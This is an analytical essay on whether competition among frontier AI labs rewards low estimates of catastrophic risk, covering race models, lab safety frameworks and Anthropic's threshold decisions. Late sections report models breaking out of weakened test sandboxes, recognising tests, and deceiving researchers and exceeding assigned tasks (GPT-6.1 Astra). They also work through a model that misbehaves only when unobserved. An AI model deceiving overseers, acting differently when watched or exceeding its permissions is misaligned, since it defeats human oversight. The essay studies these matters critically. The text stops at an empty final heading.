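In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger from AI comes from competition between labs. The numbers are illustrative and come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take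 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

In Gan's analysis, that gap has two causes. Labs compete for commercial leadership, and each lab ignores the danger its speed adds for the others. Removing only the competition for leadership eliminates over 90% of the gap. If Gan instead averages the effects of removing the competition first and removing it second, the figure is 65%. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

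However, Gan does not observe how strongly the prize attracts the labs. Gan assumes that they put half their computing power into research although they know the risk is 75%, and then calculates how strongly the prize must attract them for this to happen. Low risk estimates could explain the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from the labs' speed whether they are knowingly gambling or are less worried than Gan. In the model, labs that put the risk at about 12% would go just as fast without any competition. That estimate is within the range of 10% to 25% that Dario Amodei gave in 2023.

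### When labs disagree about the danger

In the models so far, every lab has the same view of the risk. Armstrong and colleagues' model is easy to change so that the teams disagree. In the changed version, there are two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 1. Neither knows which of them is more capable, but each correctly anticipates how careful the other will be. Team B judges the danger correctly, while team A may underestimate it.

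| What team A believes | A's safety level | B's safety level | Chance that A wins | True chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Three-quarters of the true danger | 0.34 | 0.45 | 60% | 62% |
| Half the true danger | 0.06 | 0.35 | 75% | 87% |

The teams are equally skilled on average, but a team that sees only half the danger wins three races out of four. This is the market selection that the hypothesis predicts, in addition to the danger the race itself creates. With half the enmity between them, two teams that judge the danger accurately would take every precaution. If one of them sees only half the danger, it wins 63% of the time, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 36%.

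A low risk estimate can also do damage without giving its holder any advantage. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that the least restrained player alone determines the chance of a catastrophe. Anyone more careful than that player falls behind without reducing the risk, so all the players end up going as far as the most reckless one chooses to go.

In Polborn's model, the players agree about the risk but differ in how much they want to win. In one example, two players compete in a contest that a small lead usually decides. If both value winning at a hundredth of their loss from a catastrophe, they can hold the risk at about 7%. If one of them instead values winning at a tenth of that loss, the lowest risk they can sustain is 42%. The risk could be higher still, because complete recklessness by both players is always stable too.

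A low risk estimate has much the same effect as a strong desire to win. Suppose both players value winning at a hundredth, but one sees only a third of the true risk. That player will keep loosening its restraints until it estimates the risk at 7%, when the true risk is 21%. The other player knows the true risk and follows anyway. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which the least worried actor goes ahead while the others hold back. Some safety frameworks allow a lab to follow in this way when a rival releases something dangerous. The two players still have equal market shares, so an observer who looked only at commercial success would conclude that low estimates did not matter.

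Models differ on whether more competitors increase the risk. Polborn finds that a race is most dangerous with two rivals if the players care less about winning than about avoiding catastrophe, because a small loosening of safety is less likely to decide the contest in a larger field. Gan finds that more firms make the race riskier, as do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn.

Labs that worry about risk may race even if they only suspect that a rival doesn't. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms whose technology becomes both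 more profitable and more dangerous as it advances. A firm continues whatever its rival does if the risk is low relative to the extra profit, but prefers to stop if the risk is high and the rival stops too.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other would never stop, and that news of a stop takes time to arrive. If trust is low enough, both firms race until a disaster happens, even if both are willing to stop. With somewhat more trust, they may either stop at once or race until a disaster happens. With high trust, endless racing becomes very unlikely.

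A rival that sincerely considered the risk negligible would act like the type that never stops, so one such lab, or a false rumour of one, could keep the others racing. Secrecy makes this worse. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that a firm's internal models are often ahead of its released ones, and that the longer a rival takes to respond, the larger the lead the firm can build.

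### Worried about everyone else

A lab can have one risk estimate for its own AI and a different one for a rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this case with two players, either of whom can deploy AGI first. Deployment costs *I*, and the winner takes the whole prize, worth *V*. The AI is safe with probability *π*. Otherwise, a catastrophe occurs and both players lose *D*.

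If both players would be equally safe, the loss from catastrophe is the same whoever deploys. It drops out of the comparison between leading and following, and a player goes first as soon as

V > I/π

This condition depends on the probability of a catastrophe but not on its size. With a cost of 200, a player who thinks a safe outcome is 90% likely will deploy once the prize is worth about 222, while one who thinks it is 50% likely will wait until the prize is worth 400. The less worried player therefore deploys first.

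Now suppose a player thinks its own AI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival. The condition becomes

V > [I − D(π_self − π_rival)]/π_self

Suppose the player thinks it has a 90% chance of deploying safely and its rival has an 80% chance. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, the player will deploy once the prize is worth 111. If the loss would be 2,000, it will deploy for any prize. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the smaller the prize it needs, because it believes that by deploying it prevents a riskier deployment by its rival.

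The model assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy with no more safety research than before. This assumption makes waiting look pointless, and is also why the worried firm in the five-firm example did not drop out. If waiting gave everyone more time to make AI safe, a larger potential catastrophe would again be a reason to wait.

Even so, the result changes what the hypothesis should predict. Competition can favour people who think AI is very dangerous in anyone's hands but their own, rather than people who think it is safe. They may have a high risk estimate for AI in general but still underestimate the risk from their own model, which is the estimate that matters for their next decision.

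### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player forward 1.5 steps and earned more money in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

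Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

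The data supported neither of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Participants made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their risk preferences, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict how often they made unsafe choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When the two players were level and a participant had last played safe, the odds of the participant making an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices. After a round in which both had played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. These analyses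 were exploratory, so the findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

In the experiment, race winners tended to make unsafe choices more often than losers. The rules guaranteed this because unsafe choices moved players forward faster, so the result can't show that real markets select for recklessness.

The experiment also provides little evidence about people with low risk estimates. A risk preference is how much danger someone will accept at known odds, while a risk estimate is a judgement of what the odds are. Participants could see their accumulated risk on the screen, so they had no reason to disagree about the odds. The comparison between the 60% and 90% groups is closer to the question, because the two groups had different beliefs about the danger. If lab leaders behave like these participants, raising their estimates might not slow them down while a rival is racing. But the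 danger in the experiment threatened only the winner of the race, whereas a real catastrophe would also hit a lab that had fallen behind.

### Have less worried labs done better?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a general case that competition rewards those who hold back least. Hendrycks writes mainly about AI systems, arguing that even if some developers build altruistic ones, less altruistic ones will outcompete them. The same process could work on labs only if their risk estimates differed, persisted and affected their success.

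Lab leaders' risk estimates clearly differ, but they may not last long enough for the market to select among them. Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg have each changed their tone on AI risk within about a decade. If leaders revise their views faster than labs rise and fall, market selection will explain little of any tendency towards low estimates, and motivated reasoning will explain more.

The least worried labs have not obviously had the most commercial success either. In late 2026 the strongest publicly released models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI chiefs had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. None came from Meta, whose chief executive had long dismissed such fears, or from xAI, which Musk founded when he was becoming more hopeful. A reputation for concern can also help a lab recruit. Some researchers have moved to more worried labs, as Jan Leike did when he left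 OpenAI for Anthropic.

Five companies are too few to separate the effect of concern from everything else that affects success. Google could pay for its research out of a large existing business, and OpenAI had a head start with ChatGPT. A belief that AI will become extremely powerful may also contribute to both concern and success, since people who hold it tend to fear AI and invest heavily in it. In that case, investors could reward worried labs without valuing their worry.

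Valuations also leave out most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to other people. So a high valuation for a worried lab would show that its concern had not ruined its business, but not that its precautions were adequate.

### A customer that punished restrictions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer case of a customer turning against a cautious lab. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Anthropic refused its terms. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how the government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

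On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, ruled for Anthropic. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that labelling it a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to switch to another supplier.

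A month later, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court found "ample support" for the supply-chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

The dispute shows that a lab can lose a very large customer over its restrictions, and any rival that accepts the Pentagon's terms can take over the work. But the Pentagon objected to limits on how it could use the models, and a lab can set such limits for reasons unrelated to its risk estimate. A lab that considers human extinction very unlikely might still refuse to help with surveillance, and one that fears losing control of AI might be willing to supply the military. The case is therefore good evidence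 that a powerful buyer can favour labs that set fewer limits, but only indirect evidence that it favours labs with low risk estimates.

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the appeals ruling could make other contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. That would be filtered reporting by whole companies, because a lab could stay as worried as before but stop explaining its objections publicly.

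### When does safety sell?

Customers have good reason to pay for some kinds of safety. Someone who uses an AI agent to fix software does not want it to fake the result, so a lab can make its models more honest for purely commercial reasons. The market is therefore likely to reward labs for preventing harm that customers would notice and suffer themselves. It gives labs much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that would fall mostly on other people, and it may penalise limits that stop customers from doing something profitable or useful. leogao saw the same distinction inside OpenAI, where safety research did better if it also improved a product. A lab with a low estimate of catastrophic risk can compete well on reliability, and its customers could not tell it apart from a lab with a higher estimate.

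Agreements among the labs also don't show whether competition favours the lowest estimate. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Companies whose leaders had expressed very different levels of concern could all accept it.

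### Who founds a lab at all

The market can only select among labs that someone has chosen to found. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out that several founders justified starting their labs by citing the danger from others. Amodei has argued for being at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Altman has described AI led by democracies as the only protection against authoritarian AI.

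An example shows how such reasoning affects founders' views. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is really 20% whichever lab leads. Many people could start a lab, and each of them estimates the risk twice, once assuming their own lab leads and once assuming a rival does. Both estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, as in the earlier example of five labs. People start a lab only if they think that having it lead instead of a rival would cut the odds of catastrophe by at least a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

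About a quarter of them would do so. The typical founder would put the risk at 9% under their own leadership and at 38% under a rival's. Each would greatly underestimate the risk from their own lab and greatly overestimate the risk from the others, although nobody had reasoned dishonestly. Both their public warnings and their decision to build would be sincere.

Asking these founders for a single p(doom) would not reveal the selection, because their two estimates, averaged in log-odds, give the true figure of 20%, the same as for people who founded nothing. The difference appears only if someone asks each founder for both estimates. Some labs may be safer than others, so a founder who gives a lower figure for their own lab could be right. But if all of them claim to run the safest lab, at most one is right.

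## How do labs' safety frameworks settle disagreements about risk?

When people inside a lab disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, the lab's safety framework determines whose estimate counts. A framework could make the decision depend less on whether the lab's leaders are optimists, as SUBSAFE does for the managers of submarine programmes. But the labs wrote their own frameworks, which mostly leave the final decision to executives who also run the business.

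### Who makes the decision

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specialists at the company assess the dangers of its models every three to six months and draft a risk report. Colleagues comment on gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, read the report and the comments, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic will develop or release.

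They then send the decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Usually they only have to inform the board and the trust, but both must approve the report if the decision depends heavily on a *marginal risk* argument, which is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. No rule lets the specialists who made the estimate block a release.

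Dissent gets further under this procedure than it did before the *Challenger* launch, when the officials in charge never heard about the engineers' objections. At least 200 employees can also read the unredacted report, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. But someone who thinks Anthropic followed the procedure and still got the estimate wrong has no violation to report. Anthropic also does not promise to publish the internal comments.

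OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The group dates back to the framework's first version in 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It reviews one report on what a model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the recommendation. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to comply with Californian and European law, but said the 2025 document "remains the foundation" of its approach.

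OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria, which The Decoder lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable could exclude some of the dangers people disagree about most. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework also dropped persuasion as a tracked category. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, so the law may have led OpenAI to widen its list.

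Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the 2025 versions, staff had to write a safety case for a model that reached such a level, and an internal governance body had to find the case adequate before general release. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the latest version an improvement but called its new governance section "thin". It found that Google still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

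Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta presented it as more rigorous than the framework it replaced. Meta published a safety report on its Muse Spark model at the same time. Under the earlier framework, senior managers made the decision after a central review.

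In its framework of June 2026, xAI (2026) sorts what a model does into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities that can be used for good or harm. The previous version, which xAI (2025) wrote to comply with SB 53, also set numerical thresholds. Numbers leave less room to argue about a particular model, but somebody has to choose them. In August 2025 xAI was prepared to release a model as long as it lied in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty, a rule that someone who thinks the risk is low could follow exactly.

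The burden of proof matters most when a lab decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the stricter safeguards apply only above it. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was still far enough below the threshold. This puts the burden on those who want to go ahead, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was dangerous. Under Anthropic's current policy, developers should make "a strong argument" that their models will not cause a catastrophe, but this is mostly a recommendation to the whole industry. Each lab judges its own argument for now, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good assessment.

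### When a rival is less careful

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that lets it relax its own requirements if another lab releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the provision to growing pressure on AI companies to release models quickly.

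Other labs have similar provisions. Google wrote in February 2025 that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's first framework reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that matched what was already available might not qualify.

The reasoning behind these provisions is sound but limited. If anyone can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, withholding an equally capable one prevents few attacks, and the lab that withholds it loses customers and influence. Anthropic adds that if responsible developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

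But the provisions can spread one lab's mistake to the others. Suppose a lab sincerely estimates the risk of catastrophic misuse of its new model at 0.5% and releases it, when the true risk is 5%. Four other labs have similar models that they would have held back. Because most people who might misuse those models could now use the first one instead, each further release adds only 0.4 percentage points of risk. All four labs release their models, and the total risk rises to 6.6%. Each of the four can truthfully say that it added little risk, although all five releases resulted from the lowest estimate.

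OpenAI's conditions would limit this effect, because they require OpenAI to stay more careful than the rival. But OpenAI would be comparing itself with the least careful lab instead of its own earlier standard.

The argument from marginal risk is also much weaker for loss of control than for misuse. A criminal needs only one model, but each model that might escape its developer's control is a separate danger. If two labs each release a model with an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%, so the second release adds almost as much risk as the first.

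To use such a provision, a lab has to estimate how dangerous its rivals are, usually without seeing their internal tests. Leaders who greatly overestimate the danger from other people's labs, as the founders in the earlier example did, would conclude too often that a rival had already made the world so dangerous that their own restraint was pointless.

### What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause

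In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or already had the safeguards required above that threshold.

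That edition also let Anthropic lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

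- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
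- Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept its commitment by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong replied that the move from an unconditional to a conditional commitment was "massive", and that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start. The 2025 exception makes the change somewhat smaller than this suggests, but it applied only when a rival was actually crossing a threshold unsafely. Anthropic has now given up the general commitment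 in advance, and acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

The remaining commitments depend on competitors. The first two in the table apply only to *highly capable* models, meaning those that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
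| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay if even one close competitor cannot show that its model is safe. If Anthropic had four close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of making a strong case that its model is safe, all four would do so only 41% of the time. The commitment also applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about each of them, so secrecy makes it less likely to apply.

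The policy sets conditions for using this freedom. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high risk and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must say so, compare itself with competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Outsiders could then see that the company was knowingly taking a risk. In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause when the policy does not require it, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The policy has replaced a commitment to pause with an option to do so, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever is in charge.

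### How Claude Opus 4.6 got from tests to release

In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic had to decide whether a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If so, Anthropic would have had to show that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. The decision went through these steps:

1. Anthropic ran automated tests on AI research tasks. The model did so well on most of them that they could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold.
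2. It asked 16 members of staff whether three months of work on the surrounding software could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. None of them thought so.
3. Relying mainly on this survey, Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".
4. It wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it had promised to do so for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.
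5. It released the model on 5 February and published the report on 10 February.

The tests were inconclusive, so the decision depended on what 16 people thought. Even a random sample of 16 would have had a 5% chance of including no one who disagreed if 17% of all staff did. METR (2026), the independent evaluator that Benton later joined, criticised the survey's sample size, the coarseness of its answers and the way Anthropic framed the question.

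Staff who did not think a model could replace a researcher could still find it extremely useful. Anthropic's heaviest users put their own productivity gain at a median of twofold and a mean of more than threefold, according to a post that wunan discussed in *Wunan's Shortform* on LessWrong. Commenters doubted these figures, partly because of an early 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, such surveys exaggerate what a model can do, which would make a lab that relies on them more cautious. The danger is that a lab may distrust the surveys only when the results are alarming.

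When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

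Follow-up conversations can clear up misunderstandings, but they bias the result if the lab talks only to people who gave the alarming answer. Suppose that 6 of 18 people think a model has crossed the threshold, and that one person in six misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average, seven people will say yes, five who mean it and two who don't. If the lab follows up with only those seven, it will correct the two mistakes and report five instead of six, because it won't talk to the person who answered no by mistake.

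Anthropic also used interviews to explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than earlier models. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company as saying it was confident that the gains came from human research, because the people involved said they had made the advances without much help from AI. Anthropic called their accounts its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

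Selection could affect these surveys in either direction. Staff who are unusually relaxed about danger may give relaxed answers. But the staff were judging what a model could do, not how dangerous it was, and people who join a lab because they expect rapid progress may see more ability in a model than others would.

### A speed-up of 1.97 against a limit of two

Anthropic's threshold for automated research used to depend on replacing an entry-level researcher. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, as long as automation plausibly explains much of the speed-up and the trend is likely to accelerate further. At that rate, one year brings two years' progress, so if the effective computing power behind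 AI would normally multiply by 9 in a year, it would multiply by 81.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR read a version without the public redactions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. Nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. If such estimates are typically off by 20%, the true factor would be above 2 about 47% of the time. Anthropic also relied on judgement in being fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the original speed-up in 2025.

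In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". It added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic had changed the definition of the threshold on 8 July, a week before that date. Under the new wording, the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research but other things slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant rate of progress would not indicate. This is reasonable, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a lab is clarifying a threshold or raising it just as its models reach it.

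Anthropic's next step counts against the suspicion. On 10 November it stated in its prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It could have waited for more data, as its figures came from what it called "lagging indicators", and its policy allows it to act on expectations. Zinner notes that Anthropic had warned in an earlier draft of the prospectus that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards, and that a week later it added that this had already happened. But Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on the company's news or policy pages.

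### A "low" risk from Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a published account of the model's tests and risks, is dated the day before that filing. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the research threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic's policy automatically requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that the company judges to have crossed the threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. Otherwise, Anthropic needs to arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

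Anthropic also rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). In a test environment that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, the model used files or passwords from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

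Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests and misbehaves only when it has no such suspicion. If it misbehaved in three-quarters of the remaining tests, that would still be only 3% of all tests. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. But people who agree about every test result can still disagree about the risk because they disagree about what the model would do when unobserved.

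Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases a single likelihood estimate on several such judgements. Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden faults in all their behaviour by combining its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. From each line of evidence alone, it judged such faults only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

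How much several pieces of evidence together lower a risk estimate depends on how independent they are. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of a hidden fault, and each of four pieces of evidence cuts the odds to a third. If the four are independent, the chance falls to 0.3%. If all four would miss the same fault, for instance because the models can recognise tests, they count as one piece of evidence and the chance is still 7.7%. Anthropic lists models' ability to recognise tests among the report's limitations, so two Anthropic specialists could accept the same report and reach very different estimates.

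Ratings move in response to evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that the rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since February. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters that block dangerous chemical and biological requests. A company that wanted only to look safe would have had reason to keep the gap quiet.

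### When labs held back

Labs have sometimes acted on the higher estimate of risk. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, without being sure that its models had crossed the relevant threshold. It later described the burden of this precaution as reasonable. That same month, Anthropic also narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated insiders. It argued that this hardly affected the risk because few employees could steal a model.

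OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for launch in October 2026. The model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In OpenAI's tests, it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety. The cancellation came less than a week before David Robinson publicly accused AI firms of being too careless.

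The decision is good evidence that the most optimistic person at OpenAI does not always get their way. It is weaker evidence that the company would give up a product to avoid an unlikely catastrophe, since customers also dislike a model that lies and ignores instructions. The test results were also unusually clear. Results that could support either side, as with biological weapons, are a harder test of a framework. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation seems to have delayed the company by weeks rather than years.

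Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's recent steps as voluntary and wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If a lab with strong competitors stops releasing its best models, competition has not forced it to act on the lowest risk estimate, at least for now.

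However, Amodei still considers a pause in AI development itself "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A pause in general release also does little about the danger from automated research, which comes mainly from models that a lab uses internally. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current on 2 December, so the pause had not become a new general commitment, and Amodei could end it if his estimate of the risk changed, as could a different chief executive.

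### Reviewers who disagreed in print

METR has twice published disagreements with Anthropic about automated research. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its risk report that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text. METR's November review found that the threshold might already have been crossed. It was milder about the risk itself but disputed Anthropic's description of the evidence.

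The public can learn from these reviews that some informed people who saw the confidential evidence were not convinced, which a lab's own report usually doesn't disclose. METR also publishes some of its internal disagreements. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He estimated that AI coding tools had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could achieve, assuming that the code was as good as before. He stated at the top that others at METR disagreed.

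The reviews are a limited check. METR published them two to three months after the reports, after Anthropic had already made its decisions. Anthropic could also redact confidential information from METR's November post, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, which were important to the November decision on the research threshold. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

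An outside review can also depend on someone requesting it. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not. He also complained that Anthropic conceded several of his objections in the report without changing its conclusions.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 version for clearer thinking and for covering models that misbehave inside the company, but similarly objected that it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided about the revision, since OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". The new version lets OpenAI release a highly capable model if it judges that safeguards reduce the risk enough, so an optimist and a pessimist could both apply the rule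 honestly and reach opposite decisions.

### What the public cannot see

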